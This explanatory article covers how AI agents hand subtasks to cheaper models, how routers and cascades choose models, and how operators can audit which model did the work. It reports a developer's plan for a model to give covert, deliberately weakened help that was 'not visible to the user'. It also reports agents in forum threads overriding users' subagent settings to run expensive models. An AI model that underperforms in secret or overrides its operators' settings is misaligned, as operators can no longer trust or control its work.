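# Auditing output quality when AI agents pass subtasks to cheaper models

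## What it means for an agent to pass work to a cheaper model

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a file editor, a command line or a search engine. Many agents can also start helper agents and choose which model runs each one. Developers usually sell several models at different prices, so an agent running on an expensive model can hand part of a job to a cheap one. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that set the agent to work and relies on the result, may have asked for this or may not know about it. An operator who wants to check the result needs to find out both which model did the work and whether the work is good enough.

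On 3 July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) explicitly asked an agent to pass coding work to cheaper models. Willison was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable public model, and wanted to make a limited allowance of Fable last longer. Willison told Claude to "use your judgement to decide an appropriate lower power model" for all coding tasks and to run that model in a helper. Claude saved this as a memory file for the project and added reasons and rules. It wrote that writing code "rarely needs the top-tier model", so substantial coding would go to Sonnet, a cheaper Anthropic model, and trivial edits to Haiku, which is cheaper still. Fable would keep design, auditing and anything "judgment-heavy", and would review the helpers' work before committing it. After a short trial, Willison wrote that the arrangement seemed to be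 working well and that the allowance was shrinking more slowly, but did not measure the quality of the code.

### The agent loop and its cost

A model by itself only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, runs its tool calls, starts helpers and keeps the records. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools in a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back. The loop ends when the model replies with a message for the user.

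Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven use a simple loop of thought, action and observation as their main control structure. The control structures of the other six range from fixed pipelines to tree search.

The loop is expensive because each call sends the whole history again. Suppose the first prompt has *P* tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and each step adds *d* more. Over *n* steps the model reads

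$$nP + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens of input. With *P* = 10,000, *d* = 1,000 and *n* = 100, the last prompt is only 109,000 tokens long, but the model has read 5.95 million tokens along the way.

Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching: they store the work done on the beginning of a prompt and charge less when a later prompt begins the same way. Gu and Lin (2026), in *Delegent*, list the prices for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol as $2 per million new input tokens, $0.10 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates, the input in the example above costs $11.90 without a cache and about $0.80 with a perfect one. Almost three quarters of that $0.80 is still for re-reading. Bolin points out that cache hits make computation grow in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than to its square. The bill still includes a term that grows with the square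 of the length, because the provider charges for every cached token on every call, at a twentieth of the price of a new one.

A cache hit requires an exact match with the start of the earlier prompt, and Bolin lists changing models mid-conversation as one cause of cache misses. Switching to a cheap model for a few steps of a long conversation therefore loses the caching discount. Using a subagent avoids this problem because the cheap model starts a new, short conversation.

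### The path of one delegated subtask

A subagent is a helper with its own context, the running record of text that its model reads. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the Claude Code documentation, recommends one when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents that nobody will need again. The lead model runs the main loop, and the worker model runs inside the subagent. They may be the same model.

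The lead model writes a brief, the instructions for the subtask. The harness then starts the worker model in a fresh context that contains little more than the brief, a system prompt and a few facts about the worker's environment. In Claude Code, for example, the built-in worker for searching a codebase, Explore, starts without the project's file of standing instructions, so it may never receive a project rule that the lead model leaves out of the brief. The worker runs its own loop of tool calls, perhaps dozens of them, and ends with a report. Only the report enters the lead model's context, and the lead model writes the final answer to the operator.

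Passing work to a cheaper model saves money because the cheap model does the reading and the expensive model's prompt stays short. But the lead model then sees the worker's summary of what it did, and the operator sees the lead model's summary of that summary. Gu and Lin's harness, Delegent, which pairs a strong model with a small one on local hardware, partly addresses this problem for search tasks. The worker has to quote its evidence and state its confidence, and the harness checks whether each quotation appears in the cited document. This check catches invented quotations, but it can't detect when the worker never opened a relevant document.

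### Who puts the cheaper model there

The operator can use settings to send subtasks to a cheaper model. In Claude Code, the operator can name a model in a subagent's definition, or set one for subagents in general through an environment variable (a named value that programs read when they start). An organisation can also limit which models are permitted. If someone requests a subagent on a forbidden model, the harness runs a permitted one instead, and in an interactive session it usually displays a warning that names both.

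**The harness** also sets defaults. According to Anthropic's July 2026 documentation, Claude Code's Explore helper always ran on Haiku before version 2.1.198, whatever model the operator had picked for the session. Explore now uses the main conversation's model, except that an operator using Fable through a Claude subscription gets Explore on Opus, Anthropic's next model down. An operator using Fable through Amazon's cloud service gets Explore on Fable. Two operators with identical settings can therefore get different models depending on how they connect.

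**The lead model** can name a model each time it starts a subagent. In Claude Code, this choice normally overrides both the subagent's definition and the environment variable. Setting the variable to a strong model therefore doesn't guarantee that subagents will use it, unless the operator also turns on a second variable that forces the setting onto every subagent. In Willison's case, the operator asked for a weaker model and the lead model picked which one.

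A gateway, a service that forwards requests between customer and provider, can send a request to a different model from the one on the label. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models cheaply or in countries where the official services are unavailable. (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.) They tested 24 endpoints, each a single model sold by one of three resellers, by comparing the answers with the known habits of various models. Eleven failed this test. On a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a low score shows that the endpoint does not reproduce the official model, but does not identify the model behind it.

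**The provider** can also move a request to a different model. Fable models have automatic checks for dangerous requests in areas such as offensive hacking and biology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that many of the blocked requests are re-run on an Opus model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company sent traffic for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2 if it showed signs of suspicious cyber activity. OpenAI did this while it was still refining the notices users would see.

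### What counts as a downgrade

A downgrade is the use of a less capable model for a piece of work than the operator chose for the whole job or had reason to expect. Willison chose Fable for the session and then permitted weaker models for parts of the work, so the parts that went to Haiku were authorised downgrades. A downgrade is undisclosed if neither the agent's answer nor any notice to the operator reveals it. Authorisation and disclosure are independent, which gives four cases.

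A downgrade is least troublesome when it is authorised and disclosed. For example, a customer of Anthropic's API can list up to three fallback models for requests that the safety checks decline. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response then names the model that answered and marks where the handoff occurred.

A user can authorise a downgrade and still not be told when it happens. Willison's standing instruction covers every later coding task in the project. If Claude announced a finished feature without mentioning that Haiku wrote half of it, Claude would not have breached the instruction, but Willison would not know which half to check more closely.

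Anthropic discloses the switch from Fable to Opus in its own apps with a notice and a label on the response. Whether the user authorised the switch is debatable. The user asked for Fable, and an automatic check sent the request to Opus instead. The user can turn switching off, though, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Since switching is on by default, most users have probably authorised it only in the weak sense of leaving the setting alone.

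The resellers are the clearest example of an unauthorised and undisclosed downgrade, at least where the test results match a weaker model than the one on the price list.

The definition compares models rather than results, which can be a problem in a job like translation. An operator tells an agent to use a strong model to translate 4,000 segments, the sentence-sized units translators work in. The agent gives some segments to a cheap model and returns one finished file.

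Suppose the cheap model translates its share exactly as well as the strong one would have done. The identity of the translator has changed and the quality has not. This is not a far-fetched assumption. On 694 search questions, Gu and Lin's strong model got 663 right by itself and 663 with a small model doing the legwork, while the charges for the strong model fell to 41%. (The two systems did not succeed on all the same questions. With the helper the strong model got three more right on one set of questions and one fewer on each of three others.)

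The translation job still contains a downgrade under the definition, and there are good reasons to keep the word for it. An operator who paid the strong model's price for the cheap model's segments has lost money even if the text is perfect. A researcher who publishes the translations as a sample of the strong model's work has published something false. Zhang and colleagues use the term "model provenance integrity" for the link between the name on an endpoint and the model that answers, and that link is broken here regardless of quality. But an operator who only wants usable translations has suffered no harm, and an alarm about the model's identity would lead that operator to re-check good work. Proof that a cheap model translated the segments can settle a dispute over a bill or a contract, but the decision to redo them has to be based on an examination of the translations.

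Price is a poor guide to capability. On 10 September 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) announced that requests for its model V4-Pro would soon go to the cheaper V4.1-Flash, which it said also performed better. If DeepSeek was right, the substitution would have saved money without being a downgrade. Yotta Labs (2026), a computing company, reports that DeepSeek changed its plan before the switch was due and kept V4-Pro running.

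Conversely, work can get worse while the model stays the same. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in its safety document that the model would give deliberately weakened help with some advanced AI research and that this would be "not visible to the user". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and promised that such requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a day later in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the original measure as a silent switch to a weaker model, but the passages Goldman quotes from the document refer to limiting Claude's effectiveness, which suggests that Fable itself was still answering.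 If so, even a perfect test of model identity would not have detected the weakened help.

### What the operator can see

An operator who runs the harness can discover the most about this, because the briefs, tool calls and reports all pass through software on the operator's side. In recent versions of Claude Code, the `/tasks` command shows which model each subagent is running on. Some of the harness may still be opaque. Rombaut had to leave Claude Code out of the comparison of 13 agents because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without published source code. Once a request leaves for the provider, the operator has to rely on the model name the provider reports with the response.

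Someone who **buys a finished agent service** sees the final answer and whatever notices the seller chooses to show. Anthropic's label for switched models appears in such products, including Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. The label names the model that answered. In a job with subagents, that may be the lead model, and the operator can't tell from the label which model translated segment 2,317. If the seller builds on another company's API, the seller receives the model names, but the customer gets only what the seller passes on.

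Someone who reaches models through a gateway may run the harness and still be badly placed to audit the work, because the gateway handles both the request and the reply. Delegent shows how easily calls can be diverted to a different model. Gu and Lin put a relay between an unmodified Claude Code and the models, and the relay sends the main loop's calls to the strong model and the subagents' calls to the small one. The operator owns the relay in Delegent, but a gateway user depends on a relay that someone else owns.

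Zhang and colleagues' definition of a shadow API excludes gateways that publish where they send requests. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow services that the researchers identified. Customers of such a service can still test its models by their behaviour, but a pass is valid only at the time of the test because the reseller can change the model behind the name the next day.

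## How routers and cascades choose between models

An operator can use an explicit rule to choose the model instead of leaving the choice to an agent. Most systems that researchers have built to do this are either routers or cascades. A router reads each request and picks one model to answer it. A cascade first gets an answer from a cheap model, checks it, and passes the request to a stronger model if the answer fails the check.

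In a translation job, a router turns each source segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's content. It uses the embedding to predict how well each available model would translate the segment, then sends the segment to the model with the best predicted balance of quality and cost. The router chooses before any translation exists, so it can't correct its choice if the translation turns out badly.

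In a cascade, the cheap model translates the segment first. A scorer, usually a much smaller model, then rates the translation, and a deferral rule compares the rating with a threshold. If the rating is high enough, the translation goes into the finished file. Otherwise, the strong model translates the segment from scratch. In some translation systems, the strong model edits the first attempt instead, according to Moslem and Kelleher's survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026).

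Checking the answer costs money. Suppose the weak model costs $c_W$ per segment, the strong model $c_S$ and the scorer $c_J$, and a share $\eta$ of the segments goes to the strong model. Leaving out the router's own running cost, which is usually tiny, the average cost per segment is

$$\text{router: } (1-\eta)\,c_W + \eta\, c_S \qquad\quad \text{cascade: } c_W + c_J + \eta\, c_S$$

If a router and a cascade send the same share of segments to the strong model, the cascade costs $\eta c_W + c_J$ more. The extra cost is worthwhile if seeing the translation makes the system much better at finding the segments that need the strong model.

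### Quality minus a price on cost

Both designs address the same problem. Let $s(q,m)$ be the expected quality of model $m$'s answer to request $q$, and $c(q,m)$ its cost. The best rule $r$, which assigns a model $r(q)$ to each request, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,s(q,r(q)) - \lambda\, c(q,r(q))\,\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ is a price on cost: how much quality the operator would give up to save a dollar. An operator can also set a budget and maximise quality within it, which comes to much the same thing. With one weak model $W$ and one strong model $S$, a router should pick the strong model when

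$$s(q,S) - s(q,W) > \lambda\,\big[c(q,S) - c(q,W)\big]$$

Suppose quality is the chance of a correct answer, a correct answer is worth $1 to the operator, and the weak model costs 1 cent per request while the strong one costs 5 cents. The strong model is then worth using only if it raises the chance of success by more than 4 percentage points. The weak model should get the easy questions that both models would answer correctly, and also the questions so hard that both would fail. A router that predicts only difficulty will waste money by sending those hardest questions to the strong model. *RouteLMT* (2026) describes a translation router that avoids this by predicting the strong model's gain over the weak one.

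The condition changes slightly in a cascade, because the operator has already paid for the weak answer. Deferring to the strong model makes sense when the expected improvement, given the weak answer's score, is worth more than the strong model's full cost.

### The cost-quality curve and the hindsight oracle

Changing the price or the threshold moves a system between using only the weak model and using only the strong one. The cost-quality curve plots average quality against cost at each setting. Assigning requests at random gives a straight line between the two ends, so a router's choices are better than random only where its curve is above that line.

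Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, measure this with the "performance gap recovered". If $r$ is a system's average score, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{r(\text{router}) - r(W)}{r(S) - r(W)}$$

One measure of a router is the smallest share of requests that must go to the strong model to recover, say, half of the quality gap between it and the cheaper model. A router that assigns requests at random has to send about half of them to the strong model to do this.

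This measure is more informative than the common claim that a system keeps some percentage of the strong model's quality. One of Ong and colleagues' systems scored 8.8 on MT Bench, a test of open-ended questions, which is 95% of GPT-4's 9.3. But that score recovers half the gap between the weak model and GPT-4, so the weak model must have scored about 8.3 by itself, which is 89% of GPT-4's score.

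Researchers often compare routers with a hindsight oracle, an imaginary router that knows in advance which models will answer each question correctly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, define its accuracy over $N$ questions as

$$A_{\text{oracle}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{m} Y_{i,m}$$

where $Y_{i,m}$ is 1 if model $m$ gets question $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle therefore scores a point whenever any model in the pool is right. Its lead over real routers can be enormous. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares 10 routing methods over 21 datasets and 33 models. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best single model in that comparison averaged 68.01, the best router 71.94 and the oracle 91.64.

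Some of the oracle's lead is luck. Suppose two models each have an independent 50% chance of getting any question right. At least one will be right on about 75% of the questions, so the oracle scores about 75%, but no router can expect more than 50%. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calls this bias the "optimizer's curse" and finds it in the early oracle estimates.

How much of the oracle's lead is luck depends on the models. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, compared five training runs of the same vision-language model and found that chance could reproduce 0.096 of an apparent oracle gap of 0.113. Lu and colleagues used nine different models and found that luck explained much less of the lead. When they replaced single answers with the majority result of ten attempts, the oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left about 93%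 of its lead over the best router. Some luck remains, because a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly can still get most of its ten attempts right or wrong by chance. Still, most of the gap in their data probably reflects real differences between models. A router may be unable to exploit those differences if nothing in the question reveals them.

### From FrugalGPT to RouteLLM

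Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, built a cascade of up to three commercial models. It decided whether to accept each answer using a reliability score from DistilBERT, a small text model that they trained to predict whether an answer was correct. In one task, the models had to tell from a financial headline which way the gold price was moving. The cheap model GPT-J answered first, and the cascade accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise a second cheap model, J1-L, answered, with a threshold of 0.37, and any remaining headlines went to GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and was 1.5% more accurate, because the cheap models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong.

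The cascade matched the best single model's accuracy while cutting costs by 98% on the headlines, 73% on a legal task and 59% on a reading task. Chen and colleagues note that the method needs labelled examples, which should resemble the questions it will be used on.

The router in Ding, Mallick and colleagues' *Hybrid LLM* (2024) chooses between a small and a large model based on the predicted difficulty of each request. Its training labels came from BARTScore, an automatic measure of text quality. Ding and colleagues report up to 40% fewer calls to the large model with no drop in quality. The result depends heavily on how close the two models are in performance. For other pairs, Moslem and Kelleher report that sending 40% of requests to the small model lowered the score by about 4% when the gap was medium and by up to 10.3% when it was large.

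Ong and colleagues trained their routers on about 65,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The routers learned to estimate the probability that a strong model would beat a weak one on a given question. They send the question to the strong model if that probability reaches a threshold.

The best router, choosing between GPT-4 and the weaker Mixtral 8x7B, recovered half of the quality gap between them on MT Bench while sending only 13.4% of questions to GPT-4. Its training data included extra comparisons judged by GPT-4, and a language model also graded the MT Bench answers, so the router may have learned some of the preferences that such graders share. When trained only on votes from Chatbot Arena, all four of Ong and colleagues' routers did about as well as random assignment on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam,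 and slightly worse than random on school mathematics problems. The researchers attribute these results to the difference between those questions and the ones people ask on Chatbot Arena.

### What later tests found

By 2026 there were dozens of routing methods. *LLMRouterBench* reports that, under equal conditions, most methods perform about the same, and several, including widely used commercial routers, don't reliably beat a simple baseline.

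Lu and colleagues tested 21 routers on five benchmarks. On average, the top five routers differed by only 0.22 percentage points. The best configurations were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. A simple method that finds similar past questions and picks the model that worked on them was close to the top on every benchmark. Ten times more training data, combined with larger encoders and fine-tuning, added an average of 1.24 points.

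Lu and colleagues argue that routers mostly learn which models are good overall, not which one will answer a particular question correctly. On their own benchmark, questions that few of the models could answer made up 14% of the total but accounted for about 65% of the gap to the oracle. They suggest that routers may need to see part of an attempted answer. Cascades already see a full answer before deciding whether to call another model.

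Routers can still be useful, because matching a strong model for less money is easier than matching the oracle. *HyDRA* (2026) describes a router deployed to all users of GitHub Copilot's chat in the code editor VS Code. It predicts how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use a request needs, then picks the cheapest model that meets those needs. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it came within 0.3 points of always using the strong model and cost 54.1% less. On a multilingual test, it cost 37.5% less but scored about three points lower.

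It is hard to say which published method is best. Moslem and Kelleher found that even papers using the same benchmark rarely share a metric, a set of models or a way of counting cost. They also list several ways in which routers fail after deployment:

- Requests can drift away from the ones in the training data, and few papers test for this.
- A router becomes stale when providers add, remove or update models.
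- Most scoring formulas treat errors as interchangeable, although sending a hard request to a weak model can produce a wrong answer and sending an easy one to a strong model only wastes money.
- Some routers increasingly pick the most expensive model as the budget grows, even when a cheaper one would do.

The person who sets $\lambda$ may also not be the person who reads the answer. Moslem and Kelleher describe a 2025 analysis by Mahmood, who models routing as a game between a provider and a user. When the provider's ranking of models by cost differs from the user's ranking by usefulness, the best policy for the provider isn't the best one for the user. A router can therefore work as its owner intended and still give users a less useful model than they would have chosen.

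Agents make routing harder still, because one bad step affects later ones. In *Agentic Routing*, TokenRhythm Technologies (2026) therefore counts loss and cost over an agent's whole run and chooses a model at each step. Suppose a step costs 1 cent on a cheap model and 5 cents on a strong one, and each failure leads to 20 cents of repairs. The cheap model saves 4 cents per step, so the saving disappears if it fails 20 percentage points more often. The company, which offers routing through an API, reports that its router kept task quality while cutting costs by roughly 90% on one agent benchmark and 43% on another.

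Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Router*, built a router for coding tasks that learns as it works. It looks up the ten most similar past tasks, picks one of eight models, tests the resulting code by running it where possible, and records the outcome. They score each choice as performance minus 0.1 per dollar, so $10 of spending cancels out one solved task, and add up how far the router falls behind the oracle over a stream of tasks. On 2,919 single-turn tasks, the router averaged 49.98%, compared with 43.83% for always using Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.00% for the oracle.

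Zhou and colleagues also tried the routers on fewer than 200 agentic programming tasks, which involve many steps and were unlike anything in the training data. The lightweight trained routers, including two from RouteLLM, scored between 8.93% and 21.43%, below the 31.25% scored by choosing at random. The router that learned from feedback reached 62.50%, ahead of Opus at 57.14%. In a later run, GPT-5.4, one of the eight models in the pool, solved 75.00% of the same tasks on its own. If that figure is comparable with the others, an operator who cared only about quality would have done better to use GPT-5.4 for everything.

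### A translation cascade worked through

Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Smart, not Hard*, tested a cascade on the kind of job described earlier, translating a file of segments. They used two versions of the translation model Tower-v2, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The 7B model translated every segment. A quality estimation (QE) model then scored each translation without comparing it to a human reference translation, and the lowest-scoring share went to the 70B model.

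Farinhas and colleagues fix the share of segments sent to the larger model in advance because a good score threshold is hard to choose. This lets the operator know the bill beforehand, but it makes each decision depend on the rest of the batch. A mediocre translation may go to the 70B model if the others are good, but be kept if they are worse.

The cascade saves computation only if the deferred share is small enough. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations for each token it generates. Take a batch of $B$ segments with $D$ tokens each, and call the sizes of the small, QE and large models $N_S$, $N_{QE}$ and $N_L$. The small model and the QE model process the whole batch, and the large model processes a share $\eta$ of it. The cascade breaks even with using the large model for everything when

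$$2BD(N_S + N_{QE}) + 2\eta BD N_L = 2BD N_L$$

Dividing both sides by $2BDN_L$ and solving for $\eta$ gives the break-even share:

$$\eta^{*} = 1 - \frac{N_S + N_{QE}}{N_L}$$

The smaller of the two main QE models has 0.5 billion parameters, so $\eta^{*} = 1 - 7.5/70 \approx 0.89$. The cascade needs less computation as long as fewer than 89% of the segments go to the 70B model. The larger QE model has 10.5 billion parameters, more than the small translator itself, and lowers the break-even share to 75%. The same formula gives the computation at other shares, as a percentage of what the 70B model would need for the whole batch:

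| Share sent to the 70B model | With the 0.5B QE model | With the 10.5B QE model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 55% |
| 50% | 61% | 75% |
| 60% | 71% | 85% |
| 75% | 86% | 100% |

An operator who pays for the models through an API can use prices instead of parameter counts, which makes the break-even share $1 - (c_W + c_J)/c_S$. If the cheaper model costs 1 cent per segment, the more expensive one costs 5 cents, and the scorer costs almost nothing, that share is 80%.

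The cascade works because the large model's translation is often no better than the small model's. Farinhas and colleagues translated the test sets of WMT24, an annual translation competition, in 11 language pairs. The 70B model had the better average in every pair, but according to MetricX, a separate automatic metric, it beat the 7B model on only 43% of individual segments. On the other 57%, the small model's translation was at least as good, or the two were too close to separate. Some of the small model's wins are probably metric errors.

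The cascade had to defer 50% to 60% of the segments to match the 70B model's average on MetricX. Farinhas and colleagues compared the QE ranking with deferring the longest sources, the shortest sources, or the translations to which the 7B model had assigned the lowest probability. These simpler rules did only slightly better or worse than choosing at random. The cascade also gave better quality for less computation than generating up to nine versions of each translation with the 7B model and using the QE model to pick the best.

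An automatic metric may favour translations that another metric selected, so Farinhas and colleagues also hired professional translators. One translator for Spanish and one for Japanese rated the 7B and 70B models' translations of 500 English segments. By these ratings, cascades that deferred 30% to 50% of the segments were significantly better than the 7B model alone and not significantly different from the 70B model alone. The cascades may still be slightly worse than the 70B model, because a study with one rater per language and a strict significance level of 0.01 could easily have missed a small loss.

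Farinhas and colleagues state three limits. They tested only two stages, and adding stages might save more. They tested only translation, where researchers have plenty of human ratings to train QE models on, and other tasks may have no comparable scorer. The method also assumes that the small model is nearly as good as the large one, since otherwise most segments would have to go to the large model. A much weaker 1.7B model lost to the 70B model on 66% of segments, although a cascade built on it remained competitive.

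The ranking also has a weakness. A low QE score shows that the first translation may be bad, but not that the large model would do better, so both models will translate some deferred segments badly. When Farinhas and colleagues chose the segments with hindsight from the human ratings, the cascade did much better than with any QE model, so a better rule could improve results a lot.

### What an agent's own judgement lacks

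An agent that picks models for its own helpers is also a router, but often one without measurements. The rules Claude wrote for Willison leave the lead model to judge how demanding each coding task is. The lead model's review before each commit resembles the check in a cascade, but Willison had no figures for how often the review catches bad code and no score below which a stronger model would redo the work.

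Zhou and colleagues tested how well a language model chooses between models when given only the task. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each of the 2,919 coding tasks and asked it to pick one of the eight models. The average result was 41.41%, slightly better than random choice (38.75%) and worse than always using Opus. Telling Sonnet the type of task didn't help. Giving Sonnet each model's measured results on similar tasks raised the average to 47.74%.

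Collecting such measurements doesn't have to take long. Ong and colleagues' routers performed close to random on MMLU until the researchers added about 1,500 similar questions with known answers, which made up less than 2% of the training data. The best routers then needed to send fewer questions to GPT-4, about 35%, to close half of the quality gap between it and the weaker model.

A fixed cut-off also makes the work easier to audit. If the translation cascade defers 40% of a 4,000-segment file, the operator knows that the 70B model translated 1,600 segments and has a QE score for each of the 2,400 that the small model kept. If the operator suspects a problem, they can start with the lowest scores. An agent that divides the same file by its own judgement may leave no scores and divide the file differently on a second run.

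## How an agent chooses which model does a subtask

In current coding agents, the lead model chooses a worker model by filling in an optional field in a tool call. If it leaves the field empty, the harness checks settings in a fixed order to find a model. The harness also sends the lead model a description of the tool, which explains the field and may advise when to use it. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reprints the descriptions that Claude Code (version 2.1.309) and Codex (version 0.147.0) were using on 23 October 2026.

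### The call that starts a subagent

In Claude Code, the lead model starts a subagent by calling a tool named Agent. A call that gave the first 500 segments of a translation job to Haiku would look roughly like this:

```
Agent(
  description   = "Translate segments 1-500",
  prompt        = "Translate part1.csv from English into Spanish ...",
  subagent_type = "general-purpose",
  model         = "haiku"
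)
```

Only the description and prompt fields are required. The `subagent_type` field selects a kind of helper, such as Explore for searching files, and each kind's definition may specify a model. The `model` field accepts sonnet, opus, haiku or fable. Anthropic's description of the tool covers what happens if this field is empty, but not the four models' prices or strengths.

A neighbouring field, `effort`, controls how much the worker reasons. Anthropic tells the lead model to set it only when the user or a standing instruction asks for a particular level, "never on your own judgment". It puts no such limit on the `model` field. A lead model that follows these instructions to the letter can therefore replace Opus with Haiku unprompted, but can't tell Opus to think less. (Park and colleagues captured this text in a session led by OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, and Anthropic may word it differently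 for its own models.)

OpenAI is stricter in Codex, where the tool is called `spawn_agent`. OpenAI tells the lead model that a worker should normally run on the same model as the lead. The lead model should name another only if the user asks for one or there is "a clear task-specific reason". OpenAI also forbids starting subagents unless the user or a project's instructions ask for them, and a request for thorough research doesn't count. *Subagents*, part of OpenAI's public documentation for Codex, describes the same policy to users. However, a lead model that disregarded these instructions could still fill in the model field.

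Codex's tool description lists five models with a line about each. GPT-5.6-Sol is listed as the "latest frontier agentic coding model" and GPT-5.6-Luna as "fast and affordable". All five were older than GPT-6.1-Sol, which Park and colleagues were already using in their tests. A lead agent running on GPT-6.1-Sol that chose the model with the most impressive label would have passed the subtask to an older model.

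### Which setting wins

As of October 2026, Claude Code runs a subagent on the first of these that exists:

1. the model named in the call;
2. the model named in the helper's definition;
3. the default that the operator has configured for subagents;
4. the lead model's own model.

The one exception in the tool description is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. A fork always runs on the same model as the lead, and the harness ignores the `model` field.

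The order was different a few months earlier. brewpirate's *Agents Overview*, a third-party guide from May 2026, put the operator's environment variable first, ahead of the model named in the call. So did The Prompt Shelf's *AI Claude Code Subagents Multi-Agent AGENTS.md Reference 2026*, as it stood in June. By October the variable had dropped to third. Setting it to Opus in the spring guaranteed that subagents would use Opus, but by the autumn the same setting was only a fallback.

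The model can also depend on which helper definition applies, because two definitions can have the same name. According to brewpirate, a definition in the organisation's managed settings takes priority, followed by one given on the command line, then one in the project folder, the user's own folder and a plugin. Suppose an operator has a personal helper called "translator" that runs on Opus, and a colleague adds a "translator" that runs on Haiku to the project. The project's version takes priority, so a call to "translator" that names no model goes to Haiku. Anthropic gives Claude Code's catch-all helper no model of its own, so this step doesn't apply to it.

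Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a similar order of precedence. In the forum thread *Subagents are spawned with old models (opus 4.5, sonnet 4.5)*, a staff member said that a model named in the call overrides the one in the subagent's definition. If neither names a model, the subagent uses the chat's model. The staff member said the old models appeared because some of the user's definitions still named them. A definition keeps its model until someone edits it, so one that named the strongest model available a year ago may now cause a downgrade.

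Cursor staff wrote in *Cursor Agent ignores Opus 4.6 Max when using subagents* that the company intentionally uses faster models for its built-in helpers, which search code, run commands and browse, to save time and money. In *Cursor subagent default model*, staff said that on the free plan and older price plans these helpers always run on Composer, Cursor's own model, unless the user turns on the more expensive Max Mode.

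Some harnesses don't use a cheaper model for subtasks by default. *Deep Agent*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an agent in the institute's Inspect testing framework whose subagents all inherit the parent's model by default.

### When the worker costs more than expected

A lead model that can override the operator's settings can pick a more expensive model as well as a cheaper one. In July 2026 a Cursor user chose Grok 4.5 for a debugging session and then found that Claude Sonnet 5 had used 4 million tokens. The user reported this on Cursor's forum as *While using Grok 4.5 High, it randomly switched to Sonnet 5 High*. Staff replied that the lead model had started a subagent labelled "Strip debug instrumentation" and picked Sonnet for it. They said that this choice overrides both the main model and the subagent setting, and that Cursor's documentation didn't yet mention this.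 The user asked for the usage back and reported that the company refused.

Removing debugging code sounds like one of the easier parts of the job, so it's hard to see why it needed a model that Cursor's staff describe as expensive. Other users in the thread had similar complaints. One explicitly set subagents to Grok but got Claude Sonnet. Another set the Explore helper to inherit Grok, but it often ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the user said had wasted at least 11% of a usage allowance.

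In *Agent launches expensive Task subagents / high-tier models without explicit user consent*, also from July, a user gave Grok 4.5 a long plan and told it not to stop until everything was done. According to the user, the agent started subagents on expensive models, hit a usage limit, switched models and began another long run. The user interrupted it and reverted the work. Staff replied that subagents on that price plan were meant to run on the session's model, and that the agent's tendency to choose premium models was a known issue.

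Cursor's staff have been inconsistent about whether this is a fault. In *Parent agent overrides subagent model settings by explicitly passing model*, a user had picked Composer 2.5 for subagents but repeatedly got versions of Opus, and staff called it a "known bug". In the Grok debugging thread, they called it "known behavior". Part of the trouble is that the setting many of these users relied on is misleading, because it controls only the Explore helper.

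The harness may also sometimes be at fault. In *Task subagent model*, a user reported that a helper defined to inherit Grok 4.5 ran on GPT-5.5, while helpers whose definitions named Composer worked correctly. The user could not tell whether the lead model had specified GPT-5.5 or the harness had failed to apply the definition.

These threads show that the problem exists, because staff confirmed how it happens. They don't show how common it is, or whether agents wrongly choose expensive models more often than cheap ones. A user who gets an unexpectedly large bill has a reason to investigate and complain, while one whose subtask went to a cheaper model may never notice.

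The two main workarounds staff recommended were asking for a particular subagent model in the prompt and turning off expensive models in the settings so that the lead model can't pick them. Turning models off is safer because it doesn't depend on the lead model following an instruction. An operator worried about downgrades could presumably turn off the weak models instead, although this may not affect built-in helpers that always run on Composer.

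### How often models delegate

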